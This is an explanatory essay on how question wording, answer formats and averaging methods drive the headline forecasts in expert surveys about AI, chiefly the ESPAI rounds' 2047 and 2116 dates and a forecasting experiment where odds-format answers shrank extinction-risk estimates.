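# How question wording and averaging methods set the headline number in expert surveys about AI

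## How an expert survey becomes one number

Surveys of AI experts ask researchers when machines will match human workers, and how likely advanced AI is to turn out extremely badly. Researchers have run such surveys since at least 2009. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has carried out four times since 2016, led by Katja Grace. The paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Most readers, though, see ESPAI's results as a single figure, such as human-level AI by 2047 or a 5% chance of human extinction.

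The 2047 figure is one of three dates drawn from the October 2023 survey round. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and an even chance that they can do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, merged the two sets of answers, combined them by a different method and arrived at 2073. None of the three dates comes from an arithmetic error, and each follows from choices that a careful analyst could defend.

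### Who answers, and what they fill in

For the 2023 round, the team tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. Emails to 1,607 of those addresses bounced or failed, leaving 18,459 people. Of these, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

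The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that strong views on AI risk would have less influence on who took part. It offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 15 minutes. The team had first run a small trial, offering money to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%, and the group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate. About 95% of those who started the questionnaire finished it. Critics still dispute whether the 15% who took part hold similar views to those who did not.

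Earlier rounds were smaller, with 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022, and drew only on NeurIPS and ICML. The rounds are comparable because the questions have stayed almost identical. The even-chance date for every task was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2060 in the 2022 round and 2047 in the 2023 round. AI Impacts has also published the 2024 results, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests another move towards earlier dates. AI Impacts describes this round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 respondents in 2023. The 2023 round remains the easiest to analyse because it has a full journal paper, public data and an outside reanalysis with open code.

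The 2023 survey assigned questions at random, and no respondent saw the whole questionnaire. Most questions went to between 5% and 50% of the sample, which is why the paper's counts vary so much from one question to the next. The team analysed 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had only 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns every occupation rather than every task. AI Impacts says that on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, in response to critics who took the small counts as a sign that people had skipped questions. It adds that because chance decided who saw each question, the smaller group is a fair sample of everyone who took part.

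Each respondent was also randomly assigned one of two answer formats for the whole survey. Half used the fixed-probabilities format and estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half used the fixed-years format and estimated the probability that the milestone would have arrived by certain dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years after the survey. For HLMI the last date was 40 years after the survey, a mistake from an earlier round that the team kept so that the rounds would match.

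Either way, a respondent supplied only three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone. Adamczewski points out that respondents typed these numbers into text boxes and never saw the curves that analysts later fitted to them.

### Mean, median and curve, with five answers

To illustrate the statistics, suppose five experts each estimate how likely a milestone is within 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, and name the year in which the chance reaches 50%.

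| Expert | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 30 years | Within 40 years | Own 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 80% | 85% | year 10 |
| B | 20% | 50% | 65% | 75% | year 20 |
| C | 5% | 25% | 50% | 60% | year 30 |
| D | 0% | 5% | 20% | 30% | year 60 |
| E | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | year 500 |
| Mean | 15% | 30% | 43% | 50% | year 124 |
| Median | 5% | 25% | 50% | 60% | year 30 |

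The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted by size. Percentiles mark other positions in the sorted list. The 25th percentile of the five dates, a quarter of the way up, is year 20, and the 75th is year 60. Each expert's row of probabilities, read from left to right, is a cumulative curve. It shows the chance that the milestone has arrived by each year, so it can never fall.

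There are several ways to combine the five experts' answers into one date for the milestone. The median of their own dates is year 30. The mean is year 124, which is later than four of the five experts expect. Averaging the probabilities in each column gives the mean curve, in the second row from the bottom, which reaches 50% in year 40.

Expert E causes most of the disagreement between these figures. E's answer of year 500 dominates the average of the dates. When probabilities are averaged instead, the lowest E can enter is zero, which lowers the curve but does not delay it by centuries. The median date would still be year 30 if E had said year 70, or never. The median curve, made from the middle probability in each column, also reaches 50% in year 30, because the middle probability reaches 50% when the middle expert does.

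### From questionnaire to headline

ESPAI's date for human-level AI comes from a similar exercise with 1,714 people. Getting from the questionnaire to the figure in a news story takes six decisions.

1. Define the milestone. ESPAI has one definition in terms of tasks and another in terms of occupations, and the choice between them moves the 2023 date by 69 years.

2. Choose the answer format. Respondents who had to supply probabilities for given years produced systematically later forecasts than respondents who had to supply years for given probabilities, in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023.

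3. Fit a curve to each person's three points. The team first discarded answers in which the probability fell as time went on, and entered "never" as 100 million years. They then fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters. Two parameters cannot in general match three points, so the fitted curve may depart from what the person wrote, although Adamczewski found that other families of curve barely changed the combined result.

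4. Combine the curves. The team took the mean of all the individual probabilities at each year. The median would have given lower probabilities for the early years and higher ones for the late years.

5. Choose a point on the combined curve. The mean curve for HLMI reaches 10% in 2027, 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, so a writer can take a date from this decade or from the next century without leaving the curve.

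6. Report it. The paper's abstract gives the dates for both tasks and occupations, and anyone with room for only one number has to drop the other, usually along with the spread of opinion around it.

Questions about the risk of extinction involve fewer steps. Each respondent gives a percentage, so the analyst doesn't need to fit a curve and only has to choose how to summarize the answers. The wording of the question and the choice of summary matter just as much here.

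The two definitions are easier to notice in the paper than the two answer formats. Results for the definitions appear side by side, but every date the paper displays pools the two formats, and only one short passage gives their results separately. For HLMI, the even-chance date was 17 years away for one half of the sample and 34 years away for the other, and the headline figure of 24 years lies between them.

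### What the 2047 figure means

The mean of 1,714 fitted curves reaches 50% in 2047. People who quote that year rarely mention its two conditions. Respondents were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the forecast sets aside wars and other disasters that would halt research. They were also asked about feasibility and told to disregard adoption, so machines could meet the definition while most employers still had people doing the work.

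Writers often describe the figure as the median expert's forecast. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the survey's result as "a median estimate of a 50 percent probability" by 2047. Most readers will take that to mean that each researcher named a date and the middle one was 2047.

The confusion is understandable because "median" has two uses here. Statisticians call the 50% point of any probability distribution its median. Grace and colleagues use the word correctly in that sense when they compare their "median year" of 2047 with forecasts from other sources, since 2047 is the median of the combined curve. But the team built that curve by taking means, so its median need not match the middle of the researchers' own dates, just as year 40 did not match year 30 for the five invented experts.

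Adamczewski's tabulation of the raw answers shows how far the median and mean can differ. Among respondents in the fixed-probabilities format, the median answer for an even chance of HLMI was 20 years, or 2043. The mean was 1,310 years, or the year 3333. Roughly 850 people answered in this format, so a single answer of a million years would account for most of such a mean. The other half of the sample gave probabilities for 2033, 2043 and 2063 instead of dates, so anyone who wants the median date across all 1,714 respondents has to read the missing dates off the fitted curves.

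The same table shows that the researchers' answers varied widely around that single year. Among the half who gave dates, the 15th percentile answer was 7 years and the 85th was 50 years. Roughly a sixth of these researchers therefore put the year with a 50% chance at 2030 or earlier, and about as many put it at 2073 or later.

For HLMI, treating 2047 as the middle expert's date is off by about four years, which is small next to that spread. The same mistake is larger for occupations. The median answer among respondents who gave dates was 70 years, or 2093, while the mean curve reaches 50% in 2116. Part of both gaps arises because the mean curve also includes respondents who gave probabilities, and their forecasts were later.

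## Asking about every task or about every occupation

AI Impacts wrote two questions to measure much the same thing, but the answers, 2047 and 2116, are 69 years apart. For the 2016 round, the team planned three ways to estimate when human-level AI would arrive: asking about the milestone directly, asking when machines could do every human occupation, and asking how far AI had already come, so that analysts could extrapolate. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, call the occupations question "logically similar" to the direct one. Each respondent got one of these two questions at random, so a gap this large must come from the questions rather than from differences between the respondents.

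### What each definition requires

In the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the HLMI and FAOL questions share most of their wording but differ in a few places that may matter.

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Standard | Better and more cheaply than human workers | Better and more cheaply than human workers |
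| What to ignore | Anything where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury | The same |
| Feasibility or adoption | Feasibility | Feasibility |
| Status of the machines | They "can accomplish" every task | They "could be built" |
| Verb in the fixed-years format | HLMI "exists" | FAOL "will happen" |
| Instruction to assume no major disruption to science | Yes | No |
| Questions just before it | None | Four named occupations, then one that the respondent chooses |

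Read literally, the definitions imply that FAOL arrives no later than HLMI. A nurse takes blood, updates records, calms frightened relatives and decides which patient to see next. Each of these is a task, including the deciding, so machines that beat people at every task can also do the nurse's job. The same is true of every other job. The FAOL definition even refers to carrying out an occupation as "the task". It is also slightly easier to meet, because the machines only have to be possible to build.

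The reverse doesn't quite hold, because if some tasks belong to no occupation, machines could master every occupation and still fall short of HLMI. A consistent respondent should therefore think FAOL at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. Grace (2017) writes in *Some survey results!* that FAOL is "logically required to be before HLMI", yet respondents forecast it much later. Adamczewski takes the slightly weaker view that the two questions should in principle get the same answer, so he merges them into one curve.

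### How far apart the answers are

In every round with published results for both questions, the order came out the wrong way round.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 50% year | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 50% year | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap at 50% | 75 years | 104 years | 69 years |
| HLMI, 10% year | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| FAOL, 10% year | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Gap at 10% | 11 years | 21 years | 10 years |
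| Answers about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The 2016 survey's date for FAOL also appears as 2138, because the original paper gives 122 years in its text and rounds to 120 in its abstract. The difference does not affect the points made here.

Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Someone who saw only the HLMI figures would conclude that researchers had hardly changed their minds, while someone who saw only the FAOL figures would conclude that they had become far more doubtful, since full automation had gone from 120 years away to 142. The one-year move in HLMI is too small to mean much. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059, and Grace and colleagues explain that small changes to the code and data cleaning later shifted it to 2060. The FAOL trend is also weak because it compares 97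 answers with 202.

The trend also depends on which probability is used. Between 2016 and 2022, the 10% dates moved later for both milestones, by four years for HLMI and fourteen for FAOL, while the 50% date for HLMI moved earlier. From 2022 to 2023, all four dates in the table moved earlier.

The 2023 gap varies even more along the curve. When Adamczewski re-ran the original method, the FAOL curve reached 20% in 2051 and 80% in 2843, while the HLMI curve reached those levels in 2031 and 2110. The gap is therefore 20 years at 20% and 733 years at 80%. He notes that by 2500 most of the fitted curves put the probability of FAOL near 100%, but a sizeable minority stay low enough to hold down the average.

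Averaging is the main reason the two groups appear to disagree only about the distant future, with a gap of just ten years at 10%. A mean curve can reach 10% because a tenth of respondents are nearly certain while everyone else is close to zero. The median answers from respondents who gave dates, available for both 2016 and 2023, don't show the same near-term agreement.

| Years until the chance reaches | HLMI, 2016 | FAOL, 2016 | HLMI, 2023 | FAOL, 2023 |
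|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| 50% | 40 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| 90% | 100 | 200 | 50 | 100 |

Measured this way, the 2023 gap at 10% is 35 years, not ten. It was also 35 years in 2016, and the gap at 50% was 50 years in both rounds. The change from tasks to occupations moved the median answer by the same amount in both surveys, despite different respondents and seven years of substantial AI progress between them. That is hard to attribute to noise in a small sample. Respondents who gave probabilities instead of dates showed the same pattern. In 2016, their median probability within twenty years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, a factor of a thousand. In 2023, the figures were 30% and 2%.

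### Whether respondents had two different events in mind

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap. If the two definitions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the difference in wording changed the answers. If respondents took them to describe two different events, both forecasts could be sincere and consistent with each other.

The fullest discussion is an essay by a former AI Impacts employee, *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, which goes through the candidate explanations one at a time and finds none fully satisfactory. Its best guess concerns what people take "task" to mean. AI Impacts meant the word to cover anything a worker might do, including a whole job, but a machine-learning researcher may well think of something narrower, such as a well-specified problem with a clear measure of success. On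 that reading, machines could do every "task" long before they could replace an employee, because jobs also contain vague responsibilities that nobody would write down as a task.

Some of the other 2023 results fit this guess well. Respondents gave later dates for the jobs of AI researcher and surgeon than for HLMI. Taken at face value, these answers mean that machines would outperform people at every task before they could do the job of an AI researcher. Respondents also expected that within 19 years AI would be able to take a one-sentence research question, run the study and write a publishable machine-learning paper. They put the job of AI researcher much later, so they apparently thought it involved far more than producing papers. The 2016 results had a similar pattern, and Grace warned readers not to compare "math research", a task, with "AI researcher", a job, as though the figures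 showed which subject was harder to automate.

Another suggestion, from the preprint of the 2023 results, is that respondents pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. The evidence for this is thin. The same survey asked about a physical task, installing the electrical wiring in a new house, and the combined forecast was 17 years, sooner than the forecast for HLMI. The FAOL questions also asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and many answers were in fields that mostly don't involve physical work. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare (which includes physical jobs such as surgery and nursing) with 56, management with 49, and the arts, entertainment and media with 39.

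Grace and colleagues also suggest in the preprint that people may read FAOL as a question about adoption. They base both suggestions on their experience of testing the questions with trial respondents who thought aloud as they answered. "Full automation of labor" does sound like something that happens to an economy, and the phrase "will happen" encourages that reading. However, the instruction to consider feasibility and not adoption appears twice for the FAOL group and only once for the HLMI group. As the former employee points out in the essay, the adoption reading also implies the odd forecast that employers would go on hiring people for more than fifty years after machines could do the same work better and for less money.

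Adamczewski's plots of the individual answers give some further support to the idea that respondents read the FAOL question in different ways. For 2080 and 2100, the FAOL probabilities fall into two large clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. The HLMI probabilities never split so sharply. Two groups reading the FAOL question differently would produce this pattern, but so would disagreement about whether machines will ever do every job.

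Not everyone accepts that the gap is an inconsistency. The question came up in November 2025 in an argument about a different survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cited the 69-year gap as proof that a seemingly subtle change of wording can transform a forecast. Connacher Murphy, one of the panel's researchers, agreed that framing matters but replied that "tasks = occupations is reasonably disputed". Bouchard conceded that one can see why people might distinguish the two, but answered that this was not obvious to everyone before someone had asked both versions. The gap surprised even the designers of the survey that found it.

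Both have a point, but Murphy's limits how the 2047 forecast can be used. If "every task" means something easier than "every job", 2047 is not a forecast of when machines could replace human workers, and people who quote it as a date for human-level AI are using the wrong number. If it means the same thing or something harder, as AI Impacts intended, the forecasts contradict each other and neither deserves much weight on its own.

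### The questions that came first

Respondents in the HLMI group answered the HLMI question as their first substantive question in the survey. Those in the FAOL group first gave dates or probabilities for the automation of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated and gave a forecast for it. After that, they read a definition of FAOL and answered the question about it.

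A respondent who had just given theatre directors, for example, an even chance of being automatable in 80 years could hardly say that every occupation would be automatable in 30. "Every occupation" includes the hardest one, which the respondent had just identified. Nobody asked the HLMI group to look for the hardest task, so they may have answered with typical tasks in mind.

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, describes a closely related effect. People tend to judge an event more likely when the ways it could happen are listed separately than when a single phrase covers them all. Each occupation named in the FAOL questions is another way for full automation to be delayed, so listing occupations should make delay seem more likely. Multiplying the probabilities also lowers the estimate. Someone who gives each of five demanding occupations an 80% chance of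 being automated by some year, and treats them as independent, should give all five together only a 33% chance. Real occupations are not independent, since one advance in AI could automate several, but few people multiply at all when they consider "every task" as a single idea.

If this account is right, respondents gave less thought to the earlier HLMI dates. The later dates are not necessarily more accurate, because listing obstacles can lead people to exaggerate them, and the questionnaire didn't ask respondents to list ways automation might go faster than expected.

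Respondents gave a late date for AI researcher before they were asked to think of a last occupation. At least part of the gap must therefore have arisen before that search, either because the word "occupation" brings difficulties to mind or because thinking about particular jobs does.

The former employee's essay proposes the reverse of this effect, in which people asked about HLMI had first seen four relatively easy tasks and took those as typical. The question order rules this out for at least two rounds. In the 2022 questionnaire, HLMI comes in the first of seven blocks and the narrow tasks come in the fifth. The 2016 survey followed roughly the same order.

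Older surveys weakly suggest that asking about occupations does not by itself push the answer into the next century. AI Impacts adapted its HLMI definition from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who had asked about machines that could carry out "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. According to Grace, surveys before 2016 produced median dates between 2035 and 2050 for milestones of this kind. But "most" is a much easier standard than "all" because it leaves out the difficult occupations.

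### The instruction about disruption

Unlike the HLMI question, the FAOL question did not ask respondents to assume no major disruption. Researchers who expect a disruption could therefore reasonably give later dates for FAOL, even if they consider it the same event as HLMI.

The survey's averages imply a minimum for how much disruption this would take. Let d be the chance of a major disruption before a given year. If achieving HLMI also means achieving FAOL, the chance of FAOL by that year must be at least (1 − d) times the chance of HLMI in an undisrupted world. Among respondents who gave probabilities in 2023, the average for ten years ahead was 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL. The FAOL figure is about a third of the HLMI figure, so d would have to be at least 67%. For twenty years ahead, the averages were 34.7% and 12.3%, so d would have to be at least 65%.

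This calculation is rough because it treats averages from two groups as if they came from one person. It would mean that AI researchers saw about a two-in-three chance of a major disruption to science by 2033, or roughly one chance in ten each year. In the essay, the former employee considers climate change, nuclear war and pandemics much worse than COVID, and judges none of them likely enough on that timescale. The former employee also considers whether respondents expected campaigners to succeed in pausing AI, but the gap already existed in 2016, before the group PauseAI was founded. The former employee guesses that most people answering the FAOL question never thought about disruption.

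The missing instruction could still account for a small part of the gap. For instance, a 20% chance of disruption would lower the twenty-year figure for HLMI from 35% to 28%, leaving most of the gap to 12% unexplained.

### Extrapolating from progress so far

In the third route, respondents estimated progress instead of giving a date. They named the AI research area they had worked in longest and how many years they had spent in it. They then considered three levels of progress: where the area stood when they started, where it stood at the time of the survey, and where it would need to be for software to have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area". They estimated what percentage of the distance from the first level to the third the area had covered.

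The projection divides the remaining distance by the average speed so far. If an area covered a quarter of the distance in five years, the rest would take another 15. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, or about 2042. Grace and colleagues point out that this is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL.

The 19-year estimate may even be too high. The formula in the paper's appendix divides time by progress, which gives the total time from when the respondent started working in the area. The appendix describes no step that subtracts the years already worked. Since respondents had spent a median of five years in the area, the time remaining could be nearer 14 years than 19. The method also assumes a constant speed, but 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% said it had been faster in the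 first.

Other features make the projection too optimistic as a forecast of HLMI. "Roughly human level" is a lower standard than better and cheaper than human workers. A median also describes the middle research area, while HLMI can't arrive until the slowest necessary area is ready. The areas also don't add up to all of human work, since some are methods, such as reinforcement learning, and others are abilities, such as speech recognition. If a few methods were enough for everything, the other areas could stall without delaying HLMI. The authors accept that no particular share of areas at human level would amount to HLMI. They argue only that it would be surprising if most researchers saw their own field reaching human level much earlier or later than AI as a whole.

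The extrapolation may not be independent evidence for the 2040s, because its question asks about "the tasks studied in this area", and the word "tasks" may also have produced the early HLMI dates. If researchers think of tasks as narrow, well-specified problems, both figures will be early for the same reason. The extrapolation does suggest that the HLMI answers are consistent with how researchers see their own work, and that the FAOL answers depend on something else, perhaps the parts of a job that no research area studies.

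### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in several ways at once, so ESPAI's existing data cannot show how much each difference affects the forecasts. A better design would vary each difference separately. Half the respondents would get the word "task" and half the word "occupation". Within each half, some would first give forecasts for four examples and for the hardest case they could think of, and the others would go straight to the main question. Half of each of those groups would receive the instruction about disruption. The eight resulting versions would be assigned at random and would all use the same wording for feasibility and the same answer format.

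Each explanation predicts a different result. If people understand tasks and occupations as different things, the gap will remain when both groups get the same instruction and see no examples. If the preceding questions cause the gap, forecasts for "every task" will be decades later when respondents first try to identify the hardest task, and forecasts for "every occupation" will be earlier when no other questions precede them. If the instruction matters more than the calculation above suggests, adding it to the occupations question will make those forecasts earlier.

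The former employee's essay suggests that it would be useful to ask the same people both questions. If respondents see the definitions together and still place FAOL decades after HLMI, they probably mean two different events, and researchers could ask them how the events differ. If respondents revise one answer to match the other, that would show that the gap came from the framing, and the date they keep would show which one they trust more.

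AI Impacts could do this and still compare its results over time, because two of the eight versions could be the existing HLMI and FAOL questions, unchanged. The 2023 round collected 2,488 usable answers to the two questions combined, enough for eight groups of about 310 people, each three times as large as the group that answered the FAOL question in 2016.

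## Asking for a year, a percentage or odds

The date for HLMI also depends on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. In the 2023 results from Grace and colleagues, the forecast was 17 years (2040) from the half who supplied years and 34 years (2057) from the half who supplied probabilities. Either date would have been the headline if the survey had used only that format.

### Two ways to describe one curve

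Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of HLMI within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. In the fixed-years format, the researcher would answer 10%, 30% and 50%. In the fixed-probabilities format, the researcher would answer 10 years for the 10% chance, 40 years for 50% and some longer period for 90%. These answers all lie on one cumulative curve, so a person with settled beliefs should describe the same curve in either format.

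The format affected the answers to every forecasting question in the 2016 survey and in the pilot studies before it, although Grace and colleagues, in their paper on the survey, call the formats "logically equivalent" apart from the different points they pick out. In a regression on the individual HLMI forecasts, people who supplied years gave forecasts about 29% shorter than people who supplied probabilities, after allowing for gender, seniority, citations and the region where respondents took their first degree. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 49% shorter.

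### The gap in the raw answers

Adamczewski's table of the 2023 answers before any fitting already shows the gap between the two curves, so the fitting did not create it.

| Median answer, 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
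| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

When respondents were asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have an even chance of existing, the median answer was 20 years away. When they were asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, though it would have been about 50% if the format made no difference. The median probability reached 50% only for 40 years ahead. The median date for an even chance is therefore 2043 or 2063, depending on the format.

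People who supplied probabilities gave an average of 34.7% for 20 years ahead and 54.6% for 40 years ahead. A straight line between those points crosses 50% at about 35 years, close to the 34 years from the fitted curves.

FAOL is harder to compare because nobody gave a probability for 70 years ahead, the median date for an even chance. The median probability within 50 years was 10%. One person could hold both views if they expected the chance to climb steeply after 2073. The two formats disagree more clearly about when the chance reaches 10%, which was 40 years away at the median when respondents gave dates and 50 when they gave probabilities. Interpolating between the median dates gives about a 23% chance within 50 years, more than twice the 10% that respondents gave directly. Those who gave probabilities gave none for years after 2073, so their half of the FAOL curve reaches 2116 only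 by extrapolation.

Adamczewski's plots for retail salespeople show a much larger gap. About 85% of the people who supplied dates expected an even chance of automating the job by 2043. Among people who supplied probabilities, the median for 2043 was 50%, so the middle forecast in this group would have been unusually late in the other. The gap was just as wide for 2073. The median probability for that year was 90%, but at least 85% of the people who supplied dates expected the chance to reach 90% sooner.

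### How the published date combines them

An analyst can't directly average "20 years" with "30%". To pool the two formats, the analyst first has to fit a full curve to each person's three points. Adamczewski gives this as one of the main reasons for fitting curves. The pooled curve then draws about equally on both formats.

Splitting respondents evenly between the two formats is a reasonable default when nobody knows which works better, but the split affects the headline date. Based on a rough interpolation from the published figures, the HLMI date would have been around 2043 if three-quarters of respondents had given years, and around 2052 if three-quarters had given probabilities.

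AI Impacts has used both formats in every round, which protects comparisons over time. The effect of format is still larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. Switching formats between those rounds could have more than doubled the shift or reversed it. Grace and colleagues found that the shift was statistically significant among respondents who supplied years. They also point out that even the 34-year forecast from the format that gives later dates is shorter than the 2022 combined forecast of 37 years.

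Comparisons with older surveys are less reliable. According to the 2016 paper, recent surveys of HLMI timelines had used fixed probabilities, the format that gives earlier dates. ESPAI's pooled dates would therefore look later than the older surveys' dates even if researchers' views had not changed and the definitions matched.

Adamczewski uses the pooling of formats to defend merging HLMI with FAOL. If sensitivity to wording were a good reason to keep those two apart, he argues, analysts should also publish separate results for each format, which earlier analyses did not do. The cases aren't quite parallel, because a 50% chance by 2043 and an even-chance date of 2043 are the same forecast by definition, while "every task" and "every occupation" may be different events. But he is right that the pooled curve hides a disagreement that comes from the questionnaire. He accepts that "purists"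 might prefer to call expert opinion undefined or unstable rather than say that the experts disagree.

### Why percentages might produce later dates

Grace and colleagues did not test for a cause, but the published answers help to narrow down the candidates.

Respondents may treat the years in the question as hints. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 50 may assume that all three are plausible and spread the probability across them. The same person might have typed 5 if given an empty box. This fits the answers about retail salespeople, since most people who chose their own dates expected an even chance within 20 years.

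A pull towards the years on offer explains the FAOL forecasts less well. People who chose their own dates for FAOL gave medians of 40, 70 and 100 years, so a pull towards 10, 20 and 50 years should have made the fixed-years forecasts earlier. They were still later, though by a smaller proportion than for HLMI. The date for a 10% chance moved from 40 years to 50 for FAOL, and from 5 years to 10 for HLMI. The years on offer may have some influence, but something else seems to push forecasts later in this format.

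The fixed-probabilities format also presupposes that the chance will eventually reach 90%. Respondents who doubt this have to write "never" or invent a remote date, while in the fixed-years format they can enter low percentages. Hardly anyone wrote "never". The averages in Adamczewski's table imply about four such answers among the roughly 390 people who gave a 90% date for FAOL, since each was counted as 100 million years. Other doubters may have entered 100 or 500 years because the form seemed to require a number.

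Some of the gap may come from respondents misreading the question. In the fixed-years format, they should enter the chance that a milestone has arrived by each year, but some may enter the chance that it arrives during each period. Someone who sees a 20% chance in the first decade and another 30% in the second should enter 20% and 50%. If they enter 20% and 30%, their forecast looks later than it is.

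The 2023 team discarded answers in which the probabilities fell over time. They also removed answers that added up to 100% if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere, which they took as a sign of continued misunderstanding. The second rule removed 117 answers from 67 people. Neither rule would have caught people who misunderstood the question but entered rising numbers every time, so some of their answers probably remain in the data.

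Clearer instructions might reduce misreading. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, also used both formats, and its fixed-date version began with a short guide to what 0%, 50% and 100% mean. ESPAI could tell half of its fixed-years respondents that each probability should include all the earlier years. If their forecasts were earlier than the other half's, misreading would explain part of the gap.

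### Which format to trust

Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate. In the 2016 paper, they say they average the two because they found "no clear guidance" in research on forecasting. In the 2023 paper, they count such framing effects as evidence that even the combined answers may be inaccurate.

Fixed probabilities did better in a later experiment, though on a different measure. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared two similar formats among 1,147 people recruited online. One question was about the dollar's closing value against the rouble on a given day. In the fixed-probabilities version, participants entered the values they thought the rate had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. In the other version, they divided 100% among five ranges of values. Each participant answered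 some of the questions in both formats, several surveys apart.

People who forecast well with fixed probabilities tended to do so again. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the last was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 in the other format. Accuracy across the three surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy on the remaining questions with fixed probabilities, compared with 17% in the other format. However, participants made more mistakes with fixed probabilities. Some entered values that went down as the probability went up, and others entered a bell-shaped series, apparently confusing the values with the probabilities.

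Zhu and colleagues conclude that fixed probabilities are better for identifying skilled forecasters. But a survey that pools everyone needs an accurate average forecast, and the format may not improve that. In their alternative format, forecasters also gave the probability of each range, whereas respondents to ESPAI's fixed-years questions give the cumulative probability by each year. These findings therefore don't settle whether 2040 or 2057 is the better forecast. ESPAI's data could provide more direct evidence, because respondents also forecast dozens of narrow tasks in both formats. As AI systems complete those tasks, analysts could score each format separately.

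### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The two formats for asking about dates produce answers that differ by about a factor of two. For small risks, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert panels, found that the public's answers differed by a factor of hundreds of thousands depending on the format.

The experiment accompanied the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October 2022, 169 forecasters estimated the chances of catastrophes. About half were subject experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. The institute also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates. Most were from the UK and the US, according to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. When asked for an ordinary probability, the median graduate gave a 5% chance of human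 extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The researchers then went back to the same group with a different form. They first showed ten events with known probabilities:

- The likeliest was a coin landing tails, at 1 in 2.
- Dying from lightning at some point in one's life was 1 in 300,000.
- A random newborn becoming US president was 1 in 10 million.

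Participants then filled in X to complete the phrase "1-in-X chance" for each risk. The median for extinction by 2100 fell by a factor of 750,000 to 1 in 15 million, which is lower than the chance that a random baby will grow up to be president. The median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000 to 1 in 30 million.

The ratio between the two risks changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the percentage version and 50% in the odds version. These are ratios of medians, so they don't show how any one person weighed the risks, but they suggest that participants had a steadier idea of AI's share of the danger than of its overall size.

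### Odds or examples

Participants in the follow-up wrote odds instead of percentages, and they also saw a list of examples that included very rare events. Either change could lower the answers.

People mostly meet percentages in places like elections and weather forecasts, where the interesting values lie between about 5% and 95%. Anything below 1% requires a decimal point, and 1 in 15 million is 0.0000067%. Odds are more familiar from lotteries, and a larger X in "1 in X" takes only a few more digits. The examples remind people how rare a one-in-a-million event is, but they also suggest what sort of answer the researchers expect.

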